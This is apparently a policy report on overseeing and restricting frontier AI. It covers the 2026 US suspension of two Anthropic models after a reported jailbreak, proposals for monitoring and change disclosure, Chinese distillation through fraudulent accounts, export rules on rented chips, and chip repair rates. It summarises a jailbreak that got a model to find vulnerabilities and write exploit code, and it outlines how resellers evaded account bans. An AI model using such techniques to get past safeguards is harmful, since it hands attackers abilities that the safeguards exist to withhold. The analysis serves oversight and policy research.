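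Car regulation relies mainly on fixing faults after they appear. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tell owners and provide a free remedy. These duties apply even if the remedy is a software update that the car downloads remotely.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent out an update with more warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, citing its own early tests and crashes of cars that had received the update. The agency also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

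An earlier General Motors recall failed more clearly. The company used software to limit charging and look for battery faults in its Bolt electric cars, which were at risk of catching fire. After two cars with the remedy burned in 2021, the company issued a new recall and began replacing battery parts. AI suppliers can make a similar mistake by putting a new filter around a model without fixing its underlying fault. The classifier Anthropic added in July 2026 needs outside testing for the same reason.

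The car system's main advantage is that someone other than the manufacturer can check the repair. NHTSA learns of crashes from police, drivers and insurers as well as from carmakers, and it can test an updated car itself. Outsiders who want to check a repaired AI model can usually test it only through the supplier's interface, and the supplier may already have removed the old version they would need for comparison.

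### Evidence that would settle the question

Published detection rates would best show whether hosting an AI system gives its supplier oversight of how it is used. An independent group could plant simulated attacks in a supplier's traffic without warning the staff who monitor it. The supplier would then publish how many attacks the staff caught, how long it took, how far the attacks had got and how many innocent customers the staff flagged. Separate figures for stolen keys, new accounts and customers that keep their own records would show where monitoring is weakest. Anthropic's earlier test on 40 simulated attacks shows that a company can release such numbers without telling attackers how to avoid detection.

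Outsiders would also need notice of every change that could affect behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose duties that depend on the type of change. A supplier that altered a classifier, a system prompt or another component would record the change publicly within a fixed time. If the model's answers to a standard set of prompts shifted noticeably, the supplier would also update its documents. If the model became markedly more capable or refused different requests, the supplier would repeat its safety tests. These rules would have required OpenAI to disclose the change to GPT-4o's system prompt and Anthropic to keep a public record of changes to Fable's hidden limits.

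Suppliers might learn to make their models do well on the standard prompts while changing them in other ways, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or giving trusted testers secret ones. They also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Facchini proposes adding a version label to every answer. A dishonest supplier could supply a false label, but cheap outside checks like those of Chauvin and colleagues would make that riskier.

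If suppliers caught most planted attacks within an hour or two, before the attackers had stolen much, there would be a strong safety case for keeping the most dangerous models hosted. If they usually took weeks, hosting would still help victims find out what had happened, but a careful hospital would have less reason to give up a fixed copy that it can test for itself.

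## What happened when access to hosted AI was cut off

In June 2026 the United States suspended two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks because of a gap in one model's safeguards. American developers also refuse to serve customers in China, and in November the US government began to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Officials wanted the suspension to keep dangerous hacking capabilities away from foreigners until Anthropic fixed the gap. Excluding China is meant to hold back Chinese AI, which is a broader and more lasting aim. A cut-off could achieve one aim without achieving the other.

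### From release to reinstatement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cyber security programme. The company says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, government testers from the United States and Britain, and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

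According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon used prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

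The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the suspended models into their work had to stop mid-task.

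The administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass Fable's safeguards. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the reasoning more fully than officials did: export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners new hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later.

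Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique at issue involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said that defenders do this every day with other models, and that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases in the industry. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, provided a law set out a fair process for using it.

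Two weeks of joint work followed. On 26 June Commerce let a select group use Mythos again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the select group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Some Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos.

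### Fast and imprecise

The order took effect within hours, and few other products sold worldwide could be withdrawn so quickly. But the public had been using Fable for three days by then, and a shutdown could not take back the output they had already received. Restoring the service took 18 days longer than stopping it. Anthropic needed part of that time to train a new safety classifier, and the rest presumably went on testing and negotiation.

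The order was much less precise. Commerce restricted access by nationality, although the danger lay in what people asked the model to do, and an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one. Nationality is also hard for a developer to determine. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from a company's internal tools or automated agents. A developer may know which business holds the account but not which employee, if any, made a given request.

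The shutdown also cut off organisations that were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Amazon's report concerned Fable, but the order covered Mythos as well, so these organisations lost access for at least two weeks. Commerce had some reason to include Mythos, since it had fewer safeguards for a foreign user to bypass. But Anthropic had chosen the organisations individually, and Commerce could have approved a list of them on the first day instead of the fourteenth. The proposed Kill Switch Act would at least require developers to be able to suspend particular accounts.

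The order left many other models available for the same work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The US government had no power to switch off Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code.

### A small gain in safety

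That comparison is the main reason to doubt that the suspension protected anyone. It comes from the company that lost most from the order, so it would be more convincing if an independent group had published the same result. But the government published no evidence that Fable had given users anything new. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Fable's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

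Officials knew less on 12 June than they did two weeks later. They were dealing with a new model with unusual hacking skills and a reported flaw in its defences, and a short pause to find out how serious the flaw was would have been reasonable. But by the time Anthropic published its statement that evening, it had already compared the report with what other models could do. A careful government might have wanted the weekend to repeat that comparison, but the benefit of the third week is less clear.

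The suspension led to a repair, a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that one known technique, not how well the classifier would handle new ones.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless the older model's own safeguards also block it, the user may get much the same help. If that help was harmless, as Anthropic believes, this makes little difference to safety, but then accepting the extra false alarms achieved very little.

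Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a margin of safety, so that a small failure lets through only routine work. It says the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within that margin. The margin is a good design in principle, but officials who hear about a jailbreak need a quick way to tell a small failure from a serious one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

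By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability and probably on breadth. It might score high on the other two criteria, because asking a model to fix faulty code is neither difficult nor obscure. An official who focused on how easy the technique was could reasonably have been alarmed, while one who started with added capability would have seen little reason to act. Agreeing on the order in which to consider the criteria before the next incident might improve safety more than the new classifier has.

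### What Washington won

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the settlement in a letter that Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

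Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It also offered dedicated staff and computing power for government research, and a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

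Much of the settlement extended Anthropic's existing cooperation with the government, but it also put a threat behind that cooperation. The company had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it had spent the previous ten weeks discussing an executive order of 2 June, which created a voluntary scheme for showing the government new models. Bove calls the settlement a fragile truce and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a fight.

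The government may have gained more from other developers. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not consider the process optimal. No published evidence shows that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, but any developer that received such a request in late June knew it might be treated the same way if it refused.

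All of these concessions came from American companies. The order did not pressure any foreign government to act, because Commerce offered foreign users no condition they could meet to regain access to the models. It did alarm some friendly governments, and France's president warned that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

### An order with uncertain legal footing

Commerce did not publish the order or name its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking tools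 to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

More basically, using a hosted model may not involve an export at all, since the user receives only text. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign use of American software over a network had not generally counted as an export before. Commerce could argue that each answer releases controlled technology to its reader, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objects that the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and identified no controlled technology in their answers. Officials were worried about answers the models had not yet given, and Commerce's export agency has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

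Legal opinion is divided. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint is that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent standard for when to use it.

The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the June executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models, and Commerce imposed a licence requirement within two weeks. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, adds that the government had reviewed Fable before launch and was already fighting the same company in court over the Pentagon contract. That history led some people to suspect a grudge, and a published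 explanation could have answered them.

Commerce could have avoided part of the problem by putting such models on its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration created a category for the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the next administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce formally deleted the category in November 2026. If officials want to stop another hosted model quickly, they may well have to send another private letter and face the same objections.

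### Keeping Chinese customers out

The developers themselves were the first to exclude Chinese customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that OpenAI's products are unavailable there too. Some people in China still reach American chatbots by disguising their location.

Companies could easily avoid a ban based on location, because a Chinese firm could buy access through a subsidiary in another country. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to companies controlled by owners in China or other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in those regions. The rule works well enough on honest customers but much less well on those that lie about who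 they are.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how developers kept using Claude after accounts were banned. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It said they collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They relied on resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

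By the summer the problem had grown. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates was about nine times as large as those three combined, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

The developers' defences may be starting to work, however. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of a flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Even partial exclusion can hinder distillation, because a developer collecting training data needs millions of answers and has to keep its accounts open long enough to get them, whereas a spy needs only one working account for an attack.

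### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese developers have also trained models on American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, targeted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS says it wants to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

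Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Because the rule controls the chips, Commerce does not have to show that the rented service is itself an export, which was the weak point of the June order.

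"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips, or 95 servers like the one in the Sapporo hospital. Most ordinary business customers will fall below it. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several linked buildings. The rule also applies when someone repurposes chips they bought earlier.

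Data centres that already provided this much power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days in all, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that needs new American chips every year or two, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it considers those countries likely places for diversion to China.

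The rule depends on what sellers know about their customers, so concealed ownership could defeat it as it defeated the developers' bans. Concealment is harder here, since a company that rents a thousand chips for months needs contracts, large payments and a data centre willing to deal with it. Operators were already reacting in November, when the Business Times reports that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

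Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources. Z.AI's delayed model could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. People close to the companies made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect. The delays may be shorter if the companies find other chips, and the sources may have had their own reasons for describing the damage.

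If the interval between Moonshot's releases doubled from six months to a year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. The company would therefore fall only about three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release, assuming that every new model still caught up as much as before. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gap. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

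### How close the substitutes are

Cutting a country off from hosted AI achieves little if it can make or download something nearly as good. For hacking, the clearest public measure of how close the alternatives are comes from joint tests of Kimi K3 in July by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

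The gap was wider on a harder test, which used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. An attacker who wants to break into well-defended systems therefore still has a strong reason to prefer an American model.

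K3 may be good enough to attack weaker targets, because someone who runs a private copy can keep trying until an attack works. It succeeded in one of ten attempts on a simulated network, but that network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm, so the result does not mean K3 has a one-in-ten chance against a real company. The testers also called their results preliminary.

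UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The closed models they matched predate Mythos, and AISI warns that open-weight developers may not reproduce the large jump in hacking skill that came in spring 2026.

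In other kinds of work, substitutes come closer to matching the hosted models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or program that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of written answers while costing 40% less. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released K3's weights. A business that lost access to Fable could therefore move much of its ordinary work to its own copy of K3.

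K3 may owe some of its ability to Fable, the American service it could replace. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He also claimed that Moonshot built a platform for switching between routes into American models to avoid detection, according to Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

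It is uncertain how much Fable itself contributed, because the public could use it for only about 18 days before K3's release on 16 July, three before the suspension and 15 after it. That is long enough to collect answers for a last round of training but not to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. The millions of answers that Anthropic says Moonshot took from older Claude models may have mattered more. If distillation did help a great deal, K3 makes China look better able to replace American AI than it would be under an effective ban, and K3's successors should benefit less from distillation as developers' defences improve.

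### What would settle it

Whether the June suspension was worthwhile depends mostly on facts that Anthropic and the government could publish. An independent group could repeat Amazon's technique on Fable with its original safeguards, give the same code to older models, and have experts judge whether Fable's answers would have helped an attacker more. Under its 30-day storage rule, Anthropic also had records of what people asked Fable between 9 and 12 June. Counting how many users had tried the technique before the shutdown, and how many of them seemed malicious, would show whether there was an attack to stop.

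Testers could check how well the bans on Chinese customers are enforced by opening accounts that pose as banned companies, with the developer's consent but without warning its investigators. It would be useful to count how many accounts stayed open and how many answers each of the others collected before the developer closed it.

It will take longer to establish whether exclusion slows China. AISI could run the same hacking tests on each new open-weight model through 2027, alongside tests of coding and scientific work. If the gap grew from the range of four to seven months to a year or more, that would be good evidence that exclusion works. Researchers would need to compare developers that lost rented chips with those that mainly lost distilled answers to tell which measure was responsible, though Z.AI seems to have lost some of both. If Moonshot keeps to its usual schedule, its next major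 model will be due in January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres, so the model after that will be a better test of the rule.

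## How long AI chips run without their maker's support

Chinese developers that lose access to chips they rent abroad will depend more on those they have at home. Many of those are Nvidia chips that American law bars the company from selling or repairing in China. If the chips wear out faster than their owners can repair or replace them, refusing service would steadily shrink China's computing power. Published failure rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because some are for machine crashes and others are for dead chips.

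### What breaks and who can fix it

A large model runs on a cluster, a group of servers connected by fast links. A typical server holds four or eight AI chips, along with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network cards. A fault in any of them can stop the work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reports that Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model, about one every three hours. ByteDance recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months. These totals don't measure how many chips failed permanently, because a restart clears many faults.

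*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes how IBM's engineers fixed faults in the company's Vela cluster. The most common fault was a slow connection between a chip and the rest of its server, which a reset fixed at least 95% of the time. Many memory faults in Nvidia's A100 chip and its successor, the H100, are just as easy to fix. Both chips have spare rows of memory, and when a row fails, the chip swaps in a spare at the next restart.

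| Fault | Usual remedy | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connection to a chip | Restart | Owner |
| Bad row of chip memory, with spares left | Restart | Owner |
| Crash of the chip's helper processor | Restart | Owner |
| Broken memory module in the server | New part | Owner |
| Failed chip board or chip-to-chip switch | Repair or new board | Usually the vendor |
| Chip that will not start or has no spare memory rows left | Repair or new chip | Maker or independent repairer |

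The owner also has to find the fault. IBM was training a model on 768 chips when the work suddenly slowed almost threefold. Engineers checked all 96 servers and found that one had a faulty power card and had throttled its chips to protect them, while the other 95 waited for it. An owner with skilled engineers can diagnose this kind of fault without Nvidia's permission.

### Two and a half years of Delta

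The most detailed public record comes from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied its error logs for 895 days of A100 use and 146 days of H100 use. They merged repeated messages about the same problem, then matched the errors to failed jobs and to the hours servers were out of service.

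The A100s produced 14,821 critical errors, one every 1.4 hours across the system, yet Delta's staff replaced only four of the chips. About 60% of the errors came from the unit that manages memory access, where faulty user programs can trigger them. Another quarter came from a small helper processor on the chip, which needs a restart after it crashes.

The H100s' helper processors failed three times, compared with 3,857 times on the A100s, and the links between H100s produced no errors. But the H100s' memory was less reliable. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of running time, and an A100 about once every 32 years. Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s but cannot replace any more bad rows than the A100s can. Eight attempts to swap in a spare row failed on the H100s and none on the A100s. Staff replaced two H100s because of memory faults.

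These replacements equal roughly 0.03% of the A100s and 0.07% of the H100s each month. Both rates are based on a handful of replaced chips, and conditions on Delta were favourable. Staff had removed defective parts during testing, before the study's main period began. Liquid cooling kept the chips at about 40°C, and they were busy only about half the time. The H100s are also part of a combined unit with an Nvidia processor, so H100s in ordinary servers may behave differently. Still, Cui and colleagues found no clear upward trend in the failure rate, so the A100s had apparently not begun to wear out after two and a half years.

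A long job also needs spare chips to take over while faulty servers recover. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the study, recommended 5 to 20% spare capacity. The 20% figure came from a simulated job on 800 chips, which needed 160 spares if each failure took 40 minutes to clear. The 5% figure assumed each failure took five minutes to clear.

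The published version gives a reserve of 5%, or 31 extra chips for a month-long job on all 608 H100s, even though it uses a longer recovery time of 2.2 hours. Cutting the recovery time to five minutes would reduce the reserve to 2%. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve. All these figures are based on the assumption that most faulty machines return to work. An owner without support would need a further reserve to replace chips that never return.

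### What IBM's 2% counts

IBM's much higher figure counts hosts, which are whole servers with eight A100s each on Vela, rather than individual chips. On average, about 2% of Vela's hosts crashed each month over two years, and 5% did in the worst case. *ReviveMoE*, a paper by Huawei researchers (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), likewise cites the figure as 2 to 5% of nodes (servers).

A crashed server may still contain eight working chips. The board that holds the chips was the main cause of the crashes, and the links and switches between the chips were a less frequent cause. If each crash ruined one of the server's eight chips, Vela would have lost about 0.25% of its chips a month. The true rate could be lower, because some crashes came from ordinary memory modules that IBM's staff replaced themselves. It could also be higher, because IBM put chips that failed without crashing the server in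 a separate category and gave no rate for them.

The vendor repaired or replaced most of the systems with failed boards or switches. An owner without the vendor's support would need another source of boards or someone able to repair them. Otherwise, one failed board could make eight working chips unusable.

### The repair shops of Shenzhen

The United States banned sales of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. In other countries, it usually replaces faulty chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes the independent firms that repair these chips in China. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said about a dozen companies offered the service.

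One of the two firms had repaired Nvidia's gaming chips for 15 years and started on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was fixing up to 500 a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. It tests its repairs in a room that can hold 256 servers and simulates customers' data centres. The other firm switched from renting out chips to repairing them. It can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original price.

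The shops test software, repair fans, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repairers who salvage components from the dead boards of banned chips. Chips beyond repair can therefore supply parts for others, though not necessarily the parts those chips need. If most H100s fail because of memory faults, as the two on Delta did, usable memory will be the scarcest part. It is also among the hardest to replace, because it sits in the same package as the processor.

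Repair makes financial sense even at low success rates. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* puts the black-market price of an H100 at $45,000 to $53,000, so a repair at the first shop costs 3 to 6% as much as a replacement. An owner of 1,000 H100s that loses 20 a month would pay at least $900,000 a month to replace those 20. If the shop charged its top price for all 20 and saved 16, the owner would instead pay $56,000 for repairs and at least $180,000 to replace the other four.

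Nobody seems to have published a newer count of repairs, but later prices suggest that the incentive to repair remains strong. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Some buyers were using gaming chips instead.

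Owners can still buy newer chips if they can afford them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that servers with these newer chips were openly on sale there in November for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

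China began receiving a small legal supply of H200s in August, when the first licensed chips reached ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

### How fast a fleet would shrink

Suppose a share *f* of an owner's chips fails each month and repairers fix a share *r* of the failures. The owner permanently loses *f*(1 − *r*) of the remaining chips each month, so the share still working after *t* months is:

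(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*t*

The table applies this formula over 24 months, with no replacements.

| Monthly failure rate | Basis | Working after 24 months, no repair | With 80% of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | IBM's worst case, with every crash costing a whole server | 29% | 79% |
| 2% | IBM's average, on the same assumption | 62% | 91% |
| 0.25% | IBM's average, with each crash costing one chip in eight | 94% | 99% |
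| 0.07% | H100s replaced on Delta | 98% | Over 99% |
| 0.03% | A100s replaced on Delta | 99% | Over 99% |

Whether the owner keeps most of the fleet depends on repair at the top of the table, but repair hardly matters at the bottom because so few chips fail. The first two rows are almost certainly too pessimistic for a well-run data centre, since IBM recovered most of its crashed servers.

They may be more accurate for heavily used chips in China. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If failures occur at a steady rate, 1.7 to 4.2% of chips would need repair each month. The sources also said that failure rates were rising among chips that had run around the clock for years. But some of these repairs may involve only a fan, and people in the repair business see only the chips that break.

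The 80% repair rate is a guess, because no shop has published its success rate. The formula also assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, and that a repaired chip is as reliable as one that never broke. If either assumption is wrong, fleets would shrink faster than the table shows.

The shops' capacity is just as uncertain. If each of the twelve could repair 200 to 500 chips a month, together they could repair 2,400 to 6,000. That would cover every failure in a fleet of 120,000 to 300,000 chips if 2% failed each month, or 960,000 to 2.4 million chips if 0.25% did. But both firms gave maximum figures, and the other ten may be much smaller. The trade can also grow, since the larger firm went from repairing no AI chips to 500 a month in well under a year.

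A fleet can keep running after some of its chips fail. Li and colleagues built a recovery system for Huawei's cloud that moves users' requests off a failed chip and reconnects the others. It cut the interruption from 83.1 seconds for a full restart to 10.2 seconds, and it works even if the failed chip never comes back into service. In a DeepSeek model that divides its work among many small networks, losing one in 32 of those networks had little effect on accuracy. The system handles single failures and runs on Huawei's own chips, so owners of Nvidia chips would have to build something similar.

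Small owners have fewer ways to adapt. At IBM's average rate, a hospital with a single server, like the one in Sapporo, would have a 38% chance of at least one crash in two years. A restart or a new memory module might bring the server back, but someone would have to repair a failed board.

### Withholding drivers and firmware

Nvidia can refuse to give an owner new drivers or firmware, but the owner keeps the versions it already has. Keeping new versions from one country is also hard, because customers around the world use the same software and any of them could pass on a copy. Nvidia could address these problems by tying its software to particular chips, or by building chips that need renewed permission to run. The banned chips already working in China evidently run without such permission.

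An owner who gets no updates misses fixes for faults. Firmware bugs were one cause of the helper-processor crashes on Delta's A100s, and Cui and colleagues credit newer drivers with part of the H100s' improvement. An owner whose support had ended in 2022 might have had to live with the crashes, or could have switched off the helper processor, which Amazon's cloud division recommends for stability even though it reduces speed somewhat.

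Owners would struggle to write such fixes themselves because the driver's source code is not public. Cui and colleagues note in the earlier version of their study that this kept them from verifying even how the driver records errors.

Mixing salvaged parts is also difficult because, as Borrill notes, chips with different firmware versions can fail in obscure ways when they work together. A mismatch between the driver and the program that manages the links between chips can disable those links. A repairer who puts a salvaged chip into a server may therefore need an old copy of the right firmware. A careful owner would archive every version and stop updating once a combination worked.

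An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has reason to discourage smuggling, and some buyers evidently think unsupported servers are worth using, since they pay $82,000 for one that is five years old. The claim may be more accurate for the newest servers, which independent shops have had less time to learn to repair.

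### Wear and obsolescence

Working chips also lose value as competitors buy faster ones. Woodward and Rogoyski's lower estimate is that the cost of staying at the front of AI doubles each year. At that rate, a fleet that matches the leaders today would have 25% of the necessary computing power in two years, even if no chips failed. If 2% failed each month, it would have 15% without repairs, or 23% if 80% of failures were repaired.

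Obsolescence would therefore cut the fleet's relative strength by a factor of four, and unrepaired failures by a factor of about 1.6. An owner that wants to train leading models needs access to new chips more than repairs to old ones. A government that wants to slow such an owner would gain more by stopping chip sales, both smuggled and licensed, than by stopping repairs.

A chip's age matters less to an owner that only wants to run a finished model. A ministry that used a model to sort surveillance footage could keep using it on the same chips until they failed. More efficient models, such as Z.AI's latest, may make old chips more useful. The rise in A100 prices shows that old chips still have buyers, though the shortage of newer chips explains part of the rise.

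Refusing repairs could take away capability these owners already have, but only over years. Many of the chips might still work after the models they run are no longer useful.

### Counting the chips that never come back

Data-centre operators could narrow the range of estimates by publishing the share of chips they permanently retire each month, by model and age, and how many of the retired chips still worked. They would need to report restarts and crashed servers separately. Cloud companies with A100s more than three years old have the most useful records, because those chips are old enough for wear to show and most are probably out of warranty.

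The other half of the formula is how many chips the repair shops fail to fix and how many repaired ones come back within a year. The shops could supply these figures, but their customers may not want them published. A researcher could instead send a few dozen broken chips with known faults to several shops and run the repaired ones until they fail.

A controlled trial would be better still. An operator outside China could run a few hundred used H100s at full load for two years, without updating their drivers or firmware and using only independent repairers. Comparing them with a matched group that had Nvidia's full support would show how much that support contributes.

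If the unsupported group permanently lost at most 0.25% of its chips each month, it would shrink by no more than about 6% over the trial, and refusing repairs would be a weak lever. If 2% failed each month and repairers saved fewer than half of those, the group would lose more than a fifth of its chips, and refusing repairs would do real damage to a fleet whose owner could not buy replacements.

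## Chips that need renewed permission to run

An owner who loses Nvidia's support can probably keep most of its chips running for years, so refusing repairs would reduce its computing power only slowly. Some researchers want to build offline licensing into the chips themselves, so that a chip stops or slows down unless it receives a new cryptographic permission. Whoever issues the permissions could then idle a cluster within days by declining to renew them.

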